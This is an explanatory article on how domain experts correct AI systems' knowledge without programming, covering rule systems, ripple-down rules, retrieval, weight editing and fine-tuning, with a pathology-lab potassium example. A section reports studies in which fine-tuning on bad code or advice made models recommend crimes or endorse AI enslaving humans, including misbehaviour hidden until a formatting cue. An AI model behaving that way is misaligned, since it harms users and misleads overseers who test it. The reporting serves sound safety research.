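# Expert editing of AI knowledge bases without programming: methods, risks and checks

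## What it means for an expert to edit an AI system

Some AI systems let experts such as doctors, lawyers or engineers correct the system's knowledge of their subject without writing code. This knowledge is stored separately, so experts can read and edit it without changing the program. Researchers have worked towards this since the medical advice programs of the 1970s, and language models have revived the idea.

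In an invented example of such a correction, a hospital laboratory uses software to add a short comment to each blood report. A pathologist opens a report with a very high potassium and the comment "Suggests kidney impairment, treat urgently". The calcium on the same report is so low that the pathologist doubts both numbers. Some blood tubes contain potassium EDTA, which stops clotting by binding calcium. If a little of it gets into the wrong tube, the measured potassium goes up and the calcium goes down. The patient probably needs a second blood sample rather than treatment.

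Where the pathologist puts the correction depends on how the software works. If it runs on rules, the pathologist can add one, such as "If potassium is high and calcium is low, comment 'Possible contamination, repeat the sample'." If the software looks things up in the laboratory's guidance before it writes, a new paragraph on potassium in that guidance may be enough. If the software is an agent working from written instructions, the pathologist can add a sentence telling it to check the calcium before it comments on a raised potassium. These changes don't involve programming and might take a few minutes each, but any of them can affect the comments on every later patient's report.

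### What the expert changes

The pathologist is a domain expert, someone who knows the system's subject but is not expected to program. The store is the knowledge base, which may hold rules, facts, documents or instructions. An edit is any addition, change or deletion in it.

Early AI programs had no separate store of knowledge. DENDRAL, a chemistry program begun at Stanford in the 1960s, at first held the atomic weight of carbon in its program code, so adding a new element or isotope meant rewriting the code. Its programmers soon moved such facts into simple tables, which made adding one much easier. The developers of MYCIN, a later Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, built it to keep medical knowledge separate from the rest of the program. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their 1984 book, describes the earlier change to DENDRAL.

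MYCIN stored its knowledge as rules, which are statements that a conclusion or action follows when given conditions hold. One rule was roughly that if the organism is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*. The person entering the rule typed it in near-English and gave the conclusion a certainty of 9 out of 10. MYCIN then translated the rule into its internal form, printed it back in English and prompted the person to approve it.

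A separate program, the inference engine, compares the rules' conditions with the facts of a case and draws the conclusions that follow. Many systems also have an ontology, a stored list of concepts with their properties and relations. In the laboratory example, the ontology might record that every sample has a tube type and that potassium is a blood measurement. An expert can write rules only about things in the ontology, so if it lacks tube types, someone must add them before the expert can write a rule about them.

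Unlike a rule-based system, a language model stores its knowledge in billions of numerical weights, which developers set by training it on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an operation that older systems called "Tell". When someone tells a rule-based system a new fact, the fact stays in its knowledge base. If they tell a language model that a company has a new chief executive, they only add words to the current conversation. The model can use this information in its next answer, but not when it answers the next user. Developers can retrain the model on new information, but this is slow and expensive.

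For that reason, experts usually edit the material supplied to the model, such as instructions and documents, rather than its weights. The model receives instructions as text along with the user's request. In document retrieval, a search program finds passages that match the request and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A language-model agent can also carry out tasks, using instructions, documents and tools such as a web browser or a database.

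Agents can also load skills, which are short written procedures with descriptions. An agent opens the full procedure only when a task seems to match the description. The Agent Skills standard defines a skill as a folder containing a text file with a name, a description and instructions. The writer can also add scripts and reference material. Anthropic, which created the format, contrasts skills with prompts, one-off instructions that a user would otherwise have to repeat in each conversation.

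Once an expert adds or changes a rule, an inference engine applies it every time its conditions are met. A new instruction to a language model makes the wanted behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model generates a probable continuation of the text it has received.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Separating knowledge from code made knowledge easier to change, but someone still had to obtain it from the expert. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore describe this already well-known difficulty as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, meaning that a system cannot perform at all until someone has put the subject knowledge into a form the program can use. Bădică and colleagues regard it as the main reason rule-based systems were not more widely used in practice.

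The usual answer was to hire a knowledge engineer as a go-between, a specialist who turns an expert's knowledge into a form the system can use. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the job as the art of applying the tools of AI research to problems that need an expert's knowledge. The engineer questioned the expert, learned the field's vocabulary, agreed with the expert on which concepts mattered, and wrote the rules.

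MYCIN's developers described a six-step routine for changing its rules. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer made the changes. The engineer then ran old cases through the system to check that its advice was still consistent. If an old case went wrong, the two of them discussed it and started again. Otherwise, the expert tried new cases until problems turned up. The cycle ended only when a substantial number of new cases had caused no problems.

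This worked, but it was slow, and the developers considered the time it took one of the key problems in building such a system. Every correction needed the attention of two busy people. The engineer also knew far less about medicine than the doctor did, so misunderstandings were to be expected. An expert who could make corrections directly would not have to wait for an engineer or explain the corrections to one.

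Several research programmes set out to let experts edit AI systems without programming. Ripple-down rules let an expert correct a system one case at a time. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a project from 1999 to 2003 whose goal, according to UT Austin's *Rapid Knowledge Formation*, was to let people untrained in AI build knowledge bases "efficiently and accurately". One product of the project was SHAKEN, a system for entering knowledge by editing diagrams. Clark, Thompson and colleagues (2001) wrote in *Knowledge Entry as the Graphical Assembly of Components* that they wanted to remove the need for a trained engineer as a mediator.

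A biologist using SHAKEN to describe how a virus invades a cell would start from a ready-made general diagram of invasion. The biologist would click on the thing being invaded and choose "cell" from a menu, then add a virus to the diagram and drag it onto the invader to mark the two as the same thing. SHAKEN turned each action into a statement in formal logic, which the biologist never saw, and generalised the result to all invasions of that kind. Specialists still had to build the library of general diagrams beforehand, so part of the engineer's work had moved to an earlier stage.

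In *Experimental Evaluation of Subject Matter Expert-Oriented Knowledge Base Authoring Tools*, Schrag, Pool and colleagues compared knowledge bases built by experts with no AI background with those built by professional knowledge engineers to the same specification. One of their practical conclusions was that mixed teams may serve large projects better than experts "forced to work alone". This is fairly unfavorable to removing the engineer, at least with the tools they tested.

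The bottleneck remained after these projects. In 2025 Matthew Marge, who manages a DARPA programme on getting knowledge to people while they work, described a bottleneck that arises partly because people with knowledge lack easy ways to record it.

### Refinement without software development

Gheorghe Tecuci led George Mason University's *Collaborative Assistant for Rapid Knowledge Formation and Reasoning*, a DARPA project meant to let a team of experts build a shared knowledge base from their own problem-solving expertise. Nearly two decades after that programme began, his group restated the aim more broadly in *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2019). The paper presents four prototype agents that reason from evidence in intelligence analysis, science teaching, cybersecurity and surveillance. The group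 lists features it expects to interest governments, including transparency, control and adaptability through "continuous learning and refinement from domain experts, without requiring software development".

"Continuous" means that correction goes on after delivery, as part of ordinary use. "From domain experts" means that the people who understand the system's subject can change it. The last phrase means that individual changes don't need a programmer, though the project as a whole did, since Tecuci's group had already built the general ontology of evidence and the standard patterns for judging how credible a source is.

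To teach one cybersecurity agent, an expert works through a security alert and explains each step: which hypotheses might account for the alert, what evidence to look for and how that evidence bears on each hypothesis. The agent turns these explanations into general rules, using a learning method from its developers' long-running Disciple system. Copies of the agent can then investigate later alerts on their own, so an explanation about one alert may affect how they handle many others.

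The evidence for the promise is thin. Tecuci and colleagues tested the cybersecurity agent on a simulated history of one hacking group's malicious software. After training on one program, the agent detected variants of that program and needed only limited further training to detect related programs. But the expert who trained the agent also judged its analyses, and the paper gives no error rate for the experiment. The results suggest that an expert can teach such an agent, but they provide little evidence of how often the teaching goes wrong.

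Commercial products now come with much the same promise. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) says that "anyone can now specialize their agents" by writing down how they do their work. It also sensibly advises people to start by running the agent on representative tasks to see where it does poorly, but a busy expert can skip this step.

### What an edit can skip

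The knowledge engineer was a bottleneck but also checked the system. In the MYCIN routine, the engineer reran the old cases, eventually in overnight batches from an indexed library, with software that recorded every difference in the advice. When an organisation removes the engineer, no one is responsible for that work unless it is assigned to someone else.

Changes to program code usually pass through automated tests, and often through review by another programmer. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) describes automated testing as indispensable to modern development, but notes that review is compulsory in some projects and optional in others. The pathologist's new rule could change as many reports as a new piece of code would. Yet if the laboratory treats it as a routine update to its reference material, the rule may go live with no test and no second reader. The safety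 question is what should replace testing and review when experts edit a system's knowledge rather than its code.

The code of AI agents is itself not well tested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the ordinary code that handles the language model's output in ten large open-source agent systems. The existing tests exercised 44% of the lines in that code on average, ranging from 5% to 93%, and caught about a third of the faults the researchers planted there. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests rarely targeted deliberate attacks or failures that unfold over several uses of a tool.

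Written instructions have had even less protection. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 changes to the prompts stored in 243 software projects, up to August 2024. Only 21.9% of the changes were documented in the message that programmers write when they save their work, and some changes introduced contradictions into the prompt. These programmers had tools that record every version, but an expert who edits a shared document may have no such record. Practice has advanced since 2024, but *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) still lists systematic testing of prompt changes as a direction for research. One open problem is how to define a regression (a case the system handled correctly before an edit but handles wrongly after it) when the same request can produce different answers on different runs.

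Showing that expert editing works requires separate evidence that experts can make edits, that the edits are correct, and that the whole system stays correct afterwards.

The pathologist was clearly able to make the edit, but the new rule, as written, would sometimes label a real emergency as a spoiled sample, because kidney failure can also raise potassium and lower calcium. The pathologist might well know this and still not think of it while looking at a contaminated tube. Ease of editing and quality of editing are therefore separate things to measure. In *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, Pool, Murray and colleagues also divided quality into two parts. They assessed how well experts' rules performed the task of criticising military plans and, separately, how well the rules represented the knowledge.

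Suppose the pathologist correctly narrows the rule so that it catches only contaminated samples. The system may still go wrong. For example, an older rule might withhold every result in a request whose comments contain the word "contamination", including a dangerous blood sugar measured from a different tube. Neither rule is unreasonable by itself. Something similar happens in ordinary software. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes releases of a coding agent that passed the project's functional tests, from a suite of more than 300, but performed worse or at greater cost. None of those tests measured how well the agent performed on representative coding tasks.

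MYCIN's developers had hoped that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others, and could ignore how the program combined the rules. They had to qualify both assumptions, and later concluded that they had underestimated how much an expert needs to know about the whole system.

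## Deciding where a correction should be stored

The pathologist's correction could go into a rule, a paragraph of laboratory guidance or an agent's instructions. It could also go into an argument pattern, a reusable template for breaking a claim into smaller claims and linking those to evidence. The template for "this patient's potassium is high" would gain a step for checking whether the sample is sound. The laboratory could also change the language model itself, either by training it further on examples of good comments or by using a technique that alters a single fact in the model's weights.

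| Where the correction goes | How far it reaches | Can the expert read the result? | Can the owner undo it exactly? | How reliably the system follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Every case that meets its conditions | Yes | Yes, by restoring the old rules | Every time, unless another rule overrides it |
| Argument pattern | Every claim of the kind it fits | Yes, with some training | Yes, by restoring the old template | The steps are fixed, but judgements within them can vary |
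| Retrieved document | Requests for which the search finds it | Yes | Yes, by restoring the text and the search index | Only if the search finds the passage and the model uses it |
| Instruction or skill | An instruction reaches every request, a skill only the tasks that seem to match it | Yes | Yes, by restoring the old text | Usually, with no guarantee |
| Training examples | Potentially every answer | The examples, but not what the model learned from them | Only by going back to the model as it was before training | Varies, so only testing can tell |
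| Direct weight edit | One fact in theory, often its neighbours too | No | Only with a saved copy of the old weights | Poorly in realistic tests |

Rules are the most predictable, and an engineer can trace each step that led to a conclusion. But as Bădică and colleagues point out, a rule-based system fails on any question its rules don't cover. A language model will attempt almost any question, but a document helps it only if the search finds it. If the new paragraph is headed "EDTA" and the request mentions only potassium, the search program may miss it. Outdated paragraphs can also cause trouble, and *A roadmap for medical large language models* warns that retrieval is only as reliable as the upkeep of the documents it uses.

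### Editing the weights directly

Direct weight editing is meant to correct one fact in a trained model without retraining it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola.

The first step is to locate the fact in the model. In the research that introduced ROME, a well-known editing method, researchers scrambled the subject's name in the input so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the network's internal signals one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

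The second step is to compute a small change there. The chosen layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. When the model reads "Grete Stern", the input is a list of numbers, k, and the output Wk carries information about her to later layers. The editing program works out an output v that would lead the model to answer "Horacio Coppola". It then changes W just enough to turn k into v, while disturbing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, describe most editing methods as ways of making this sum as small as possible:

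error on questions whose answers should change + λ₁ × change on questions whose answers should stay the same + λ₂ × size of the weight change

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. A large λ₁ protects the model's other knowledge but makes the new fact harder to install.

The third step is to test the edit with the original question, a paraphrase ("Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?") and an unrelated question, such as when a London clock tower was built.

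Earlier papers on model editing reported success rates of about 96%. Yang and colleagues used six methods to edit a small Llama model on questions it had got wrong. The edited model then answered 38.5% of them correctly on average, with results ranging from 1% to 61% depending on the method. Much of the gap came from lenient testing. Earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest. They also cut the response off at the length of the correct answer, which hid cases where the model gave the right name and then added wrong ones. When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, success fell to about 10%. This figure is more relevant to a laboratory, which would keep making corrections for years. The models were small, though, and newer methods may do better.

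A single edit usually leaves unrelated facts unchanged, but it is more likely to alter other facts about the same subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 single edits on two ordinary language models. After successful edits, the models' accuracy on other facts about the same subject, which should not have changed, was between 41% and 65%. These figures are rough because the number of successful edits varied widely between conditions. Methods for deleting knowledge have a similar problem. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them and found that all did the most damage to knowledge closely related to the deleted topic.

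Other facts should change with the edit but don't. If an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the model should stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Luo and colleagues tested a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on models of many sizes. On open-ended questions, they reported rates of 30% for contradictions between the new fact and related ones, 20% for survival of the old fact, and 35% for unwanted changes to related facts. The new fact could also fail to carry over when the question was reversed, so that it asked for a country's capital instead of the country a capital belongs to. Similarly, a model edited to link high potassium and low calcium with EDTA might give its old answer when a doctor asks what EDTA does to calcium.

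### Fine-tuning on expert examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The expert writes or corrects pairs of requests and good answers, often hundreds or thousands. For each pair, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the good answer more probable. A common version called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The developer can later remove these extra weights, but this removes everything the model learned in that round of training, not just the effect of one bad example.

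Fine-tuning suits knowledge that an expert can demonstrate more easily than state, such as how firmly to word a comment to a family doctor, but it is poorly suited to teaching separate facts. In *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained a small Llama model to give the official code for biomedical terms. Each term appeared in five differently worded questions. After 20 passes through the examples, the model gave the correct code for 72% of the terms it was trained on from one ontology and 62% from another. Before training, it already gave the correct code for 44 terms from the second ontology, but it got 24 of those wrong at some point during training. Most of those 24 were not in the training examples. Codes are unusually hard to learn because they are arbitrary, but every example in this experiment was correct.

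### When the examples are wrong

Training a model on wrong examples can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending crimes or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

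Training on secure code didn't cause it. Training on the same insecure code didn't cause it on the same questions either, when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply rather than on the code itself.

Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer is more likely to miss,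 did slightly more harm than absurdly wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's original training text, which contains many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Making the model more like a malicious character is one way to make bad advice more probable, but it also makes the character's other habits more probable. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to such a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

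The amount of bad data needed to make a model misbehave depends on the data around it. In mixed sets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw misbehaviour once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic-persona activity had already risen at 5%, when ordinary tests still showed nothing wrong. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models became clearly misaligned when bad advice was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. Without any good examples, a small number of bad ones is enough. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 295 examples of bad career advice did as much harm as the full set of 5,900, although 59 did not.

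The largest recent replication found that models differ widely in how much bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. On a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible result), Ministral-3-14B scored 0.57, Gemma-4-31B 0.08 and Qwen3.8-27B almost exactly 0. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability rather than misalignment, and the training method may not have reached enough of the Qwen model's layers to affect it. It is encouraging that the two newest models were the least affected, but a laboratory can't assume that its own model would be unaffected.

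It is also unclear how far these results apply to experts' honest mistakes. In most of the experiments, researchers had a language model write deliberately bad answers. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misbehaviour appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. A few mistakes among thousands of sound examples are probably much less dangerous than the headline figures suggest. A systematic error, such as basing a whole set of examples on a withdrawn guideline, is more worrying.

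### Repairing a model trained on bad examples

The damage at first looked easy to repair. Wang and colleagues cut misaligned answers to 0.1% by further training the model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Removing only the worst examples before the original training helps less. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most harmful fifth of a dataset containing only bad examples, the misalignment rate fell from about 45% to 40%.

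Other remedies work during training. One is to mix in good examples. Another is inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several such methods and favoured mixing in carefully chosen safety examples. In one test in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), mixing in the model's own descriptions of itself worked better than ordinary good examples or inoculation prompting.

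Some of these repairs may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model looked almost perfectly well behaved on the standard questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked it to format them as Python code. Some misbehaviour remained even when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code. Further training on as many as 10,000 good examples left the same weakness, and so did inoculation prompting. This casts doubt on the quick repair, which Wang and colleagues checked without such cues. A medical model might pass a general safety test and still misbehave when a request resembles its bad training examples, as most of its requests could in a laboratory.

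### Weights or readable text

There is still a good case for changing the weights. A correction stored there doesn't depend on a search program finding it or on the model noticing an instruction in a long input. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* recommends fine-tuning for medical tasks where written instructions fall short.

Documents can still help after fine-tuning. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* reports that four models with medical training all did better when they could also retrieve evidence. One of them did worse than a general-purpose model of the same size. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) proposes a compromise, which is to train the model beforehand to apply corrections, then keep each correction as text and retrieve it when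 relevant. The expert could still read and delete the corrections.

A single correction is better stored as readable text than as a weight edit, because if the correction is wrong, a colleague can find the sentence and change it. A weight edit has no sentence to find. Fine-tuning makes more sense when an organisation has many reviewed examples of a skill and has already tried to describe that skill in writing.

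### Placing the potassium correction

Suppose the laboratory's system has a rule engine that attaches comments to reports, and a language-model agent that answers doctors' questions about them. The pathologist wants the system to consider EDTA contamination before it blames the kidneys for a high potassium. The choice of place can go in this order:

1. **Check whether the system already records the conditions.** Potassium and calcium are both on the report. EDTA also tends to lower magnesium and an enzyme called alkaline phosphatase, which can help to tell contamination from kidney failure. If the laboratory measures these, the pathologist can write a precise rule.
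2. **Ask what happens if the system misses the correction once.** A patient might get treatment for a problem that doesn't exist, so the comment should go in a rule. Without a rule engine, the next best place is an instruction that the agent receives with every request, since a search could miss a document.
3. **Store the explanation where other questions can use it.** A doctor may ask why the laboratory wants a second sample. A paragraph in the guidance can explain what EDTA does. If the system builds arguments from evidence, "Is the sample sound?" should become a step in its pattern for every potassium result.
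4. **Consider training only if the written version fails in tests.** The laboratory would then need many reviewed examples of both contaminated samples and real kidney failure, and a saved copy of the old model.
5. **Leave direct weight editing out.** It is designed to replace one fact with another, such as the name of a spouse, and this correction is a judgement that depends on several results at once.

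## Correcting rules one case at a time

When the pathologist stores the potassium comment as a rule, the new rule has to work with all the existing ones. In the ripple-down rules method, the software attaches each correction as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong result.

### From TEIRESIAS to ripple-down rules

In the 1970s Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a tool that let doctors correct MYCIN when they disagreed with its advice. TEIRESIAS displayed the rules behind the advice and helped the doctor trace back through them to identify a wrong or missing rule. It compared the doctor's correction with existing rules on the same subject, pointed out conditions that those rules usually had and the new one lacked, and reran the case. Someone still had to check the corrected rule against old cases.

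Developers at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney had the same difficulty with GARVAN-ES1, which added comments to thyroid test reports for family doctors. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) lists it among the first four medical expert systems in routine use. The developers maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989. As with MYCIN, they reran old cases after each change, and an edit that fixed the new case could cause an error in an old one. In such systems, each change takes longer as the number of rules grows.

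Paul Compton and R. Jansen, who proposed ripple-down rules in 1988, drew on how experts at the institute worked. The experts looked at a report, made a recommendation and, if asked, pointed to features that supported it. Compton and Kang's *Ripple-Down Rules* (2021) argues that people never really explain how they reached a conclusion but justify it, and that the justification depends on the situation. A pathologist defending "contamination" against "kidney impairment" will mention the calcium, but might mention something else against a different alternative. Compton and Jansen's method therefore applies each justification only in the context where the expert gave it.

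### How a correction works

The simplest version gives one conclusion per case. It starts with a default rule that is true of every case, such as "no comment". A correction then has five steps:

1. The software runs a case through the rules, and the expert disagrees with the conclusion.
2. The expert chooses the right conclusion.
3. The software brings up the cornerstone case of the rule that erred, which is the stored case that led an expert to add that rule. It lists the differences between the two cases.
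4. The expert picks one or more features that are true of the new case but not of the cornerstone case.
5. The software attaches a new rule with those conditions as an exception to the rule that erred, and stores the new case as its cornerstone.

When an expert corrects a rule, the old rule stays unchanged. For each later case, the software checks a rule, then its exceptions, then their exceptions, and uses the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions hold. If a rule has several exceptions, the software tries them in the order experts added them and stops at the first that fits. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of repair. The expert adds an exception when a rule is too general, or an alternative rule when no rule covers the case. The software tries the alternative when the earlier conditions fail.

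Suppose the laboratory starts with only the default rule, and three reports lead to corrections. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

| Report | Potassium | Calcium | Creatinine | The system's comment | The pathologist's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Normal | High | None | Kidney impairment |
| B | High | Low | Normal | Kidney impairment | Contamination |
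| C | High | Low | High | Contamination | Kidney impairment |

For report A, the pathologist picks "potassium is high" as the reason for the comment. That rule gives report B the wrong comment, so the pathologist adds an exception for low calcium. Report C comes from a patient whose low calcium is due to kidney failure, so the pathologist adds an exception to the exception. The rules now look like this:

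```
Rule 0: always true -> no comment
  |
  +-- except Rule 1: potassium is high
        -> "Suggests kidney impairment, treat urgently"       [report A]
        |
        +-- except Rule 2: calcium is low
              -> "Possible contamination, repeat the sample"  [report B]
              |
              +-- except Rule 3: creatinine is high
                    -> "Suggests kidney impairment,
                        treat urgently"                       [report C]
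```

The position of each rule limits what it can change:

| New rule | Reports whose comment it can change | Stored reports it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Any with high potassium | None stored yet |
| Rule 2 | Those with high potassium and low calcium | A, because its calcium is normal |
| Rule 3 | Those with high potassium, low calcium and high creatinine | A, which never reaches Rule 3, and B, because its creatinine is normal |

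In this version the expert has to compare the new case with only one stored case, however many rules the system has. Every other stored case gets its conclusion from its own rule, so an exception added elsewhere can't affect it. A correction therefore shouldn't take longer as the system grows.

The protection covers only stored cases. Suppose a patient with kidney failure and low calcium had come in before report B. Rule 1 would have given the right comment, so nobody would have made a correction or stored the case. Rule 2 would then have changed the comment for the next such patient to "contamination", and no cornerstone case would have revealed the regression. The list of differences between reports A and B included creatinine. If the pathologist had picked normal creatinine as well as low calcium, Rule 2 would have been right from the start.

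### Allowing several conclusions

A blood report can show a kidney problem and diabetes at once, so one comment is often not enough. In the version that allows several conclusions, the software tests all the exceptions to a rule instead of stopping at the first one that applies. The last rule that applies on each path adds its own conclusion.

Richards uses five example animals to show how allowing several conclusions reduces the number of rules. The single-conclusion version needs five rules to name the animals. To also classify each one as a mammal or an amphibian, the expert would have to override all five rules, which makes ten in total. The version with several conclusions needs eight, because one rule can cover all the mammals.

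The drawback is that a new rule can now affect many stored cases. Suppose the pathologist adds Rule 4, "If glucose is high, comment 'Suggests diabetes'", directly under the default rule. Every stored report can reach this rule, and report A has a high glucose. The software shows report A as a conflict, and the pathologist has to decide whether the diabetes comment belongs there too.

RippleDown, a commercial product for laboratories, works this way. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *Knowledge Builder User Guide Ver 8.2* (2021) describes a wizard that counts the conflicting cornerstone cases as the expert adds conditions. For each conflicting case, the expert either applies the change to it or adds a condition that excludes it, until the count reaches zero. The expert can also see how the rule would alter the old report.

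### What happened in pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on blood chemistry reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney in the early 1990s. It went into use with about 200 rules. A pathologist with no programming skills brought the total to 950 in about 120 working days, according to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023). *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a draft appendix to Compton and Kang's book, puts the final number at about 2,000. PEIRS went out of use after about four years because the hospital's new information system couldn't exchange cases with it.

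Members of the PEIRS group then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems, the maker of RippleDown. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006), the best-known evidence for the method, reports on 29 months of use in a customer's pathology laboratory. Experts added over 16,000 rules, and the system interpreted about 6 million cases. Each rule took about 77 seconds to add. Staff edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports, and the laboratory released over 80% without anyone checking them.

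At 77 seconds each, 16,000 rules take about 340 hours to add, or 12 hours a month in a laboratory handling about 200,000 cases a month. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, adding a rule is fast because the expert has already noticed what is unusual about the case and only has to select it on the screen. The 77 seconds therefore don't include the time spent reading reports and finding mistakes. Still, this is strong evidence that experts can maintain a very large set of rules as part of their ordinary work.

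It is much weaker evidence that the rules were right. The authors had a financial interest in the product, and they counted comments as accurate if the expert was satisfied with them. If a pathologist wrote a mistaken belief into a rule, the resulting comments would still have counted as accurate. The low editing rate doesn't show that the rules were right either, because reports that went out unread could not have been edited.

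One expert wrote roughly 1,000 rules, and another in the same field wrote roughly 9,000. The second may have wanted far more specific comments, or may have written narrower rules that needed more repairs. Either way, the number of rules is a poor measure of how completely a system covers its subject.

*Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013) helps to explain the editing rate with a larger set of logs, covering about 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories with 185 knowledge bases between April and September 2011. The laboratories released 85.4% of the reports unchecked. Staff changed 9.7% of those they did check, or about 1.5% of the total.

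An edit did not always mean that a report was wrong. Some comments were internal notes that staff were supposed to remove, and trainees liked to adjust the wording. Compton regards the rate at which experts add rules as a better measure of real errors. Experts added a rule for only 3.5% of the edited reports, or 0.3% of all the reports that staff checked. But this measure can miss errors, because staff may correct a report by hand without passing it on to the person who writes the rules.

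In one knowledge base the editing rate fell to zero without any new rules. Compton suggests that staff had decided their small changes weren't worth making. They may also have begun to read less carefully, which would look the same in the logs.

Researchers tested a rival program, Valab, more strictly. Valab only decides whether to release results, and one of its rules treats low calcium together with signs of kidney trouble as evidence that a high potassium is real, much like Rule 3. Compton describes a 2009 study in which seven experts separately judged 591 blood reports that Valab had also processed. Valab had released 29.3% of the reports that the experts, taken together, would have held back. The experts also disagreed with each other, and individually would have released from 75% to 95% of the reports. The two programs' results aren't comparable because the RippleDown figures come from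 logs of ordinary use, not independent judgements.

### Repetition and the order of cases

Ripple-down rules often repeat knowledge. In the potassium example, Rules 1 and 3 give the same comment. If the pathologist had first written "potassium is high and creatinine is high", Rule 3 would have been unnecessary. The order in which cases arrive can also change the number of rules needed. In one of Richards' animal examples, the expert needs six rules if a leopard comes before a toad, but five if the toad comes first.

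The version with several conclusions can also need the same repair in more than one place. Richards describes a system with two rules for recognising a frog, one based on croaking and one on eating flies. A toad that croaks and eats flies triggers both rules, and each needs its own exception. To reduce this work, commercial software automatically adds the expert's first exception to the other rules.

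Defenders reply that the repetition is manageable. Richards reports that experiments and simulations usually found corrections only two or three rules deep, so an expert reaches a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases. In the simulations, a program took the expert's place and built rules from the list of differences between cases. These results show that the structure needn't grow out of control, but they are weaker evidence about real experts, who get tired and change their minds. The gap between 1,000 and 9,000 rules suggests that individual habits matter a great deal.

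Rules that take a minute to write can take a long time to review. An auditor who wants to know everything the laboratory's system does with potassium has to follow each chain of exceptions. The wording of comments is easier to manage, since RippleDown keeps them in a list where an expert can edit one or replace it with another.

### Cases that nobody stored

A more serious objection is that the method checks a new rule only against cases that once caused trouble. Cases the system has always handled correctly are not stored as cornerstones, so they are never checked. Under Rule 3, for example, if a patient has kidney failure and the sample is also contaminated, the report will show high potassium, low calcium and high creatinine, and the system will advise urgent treatment because of a false potassium reading.

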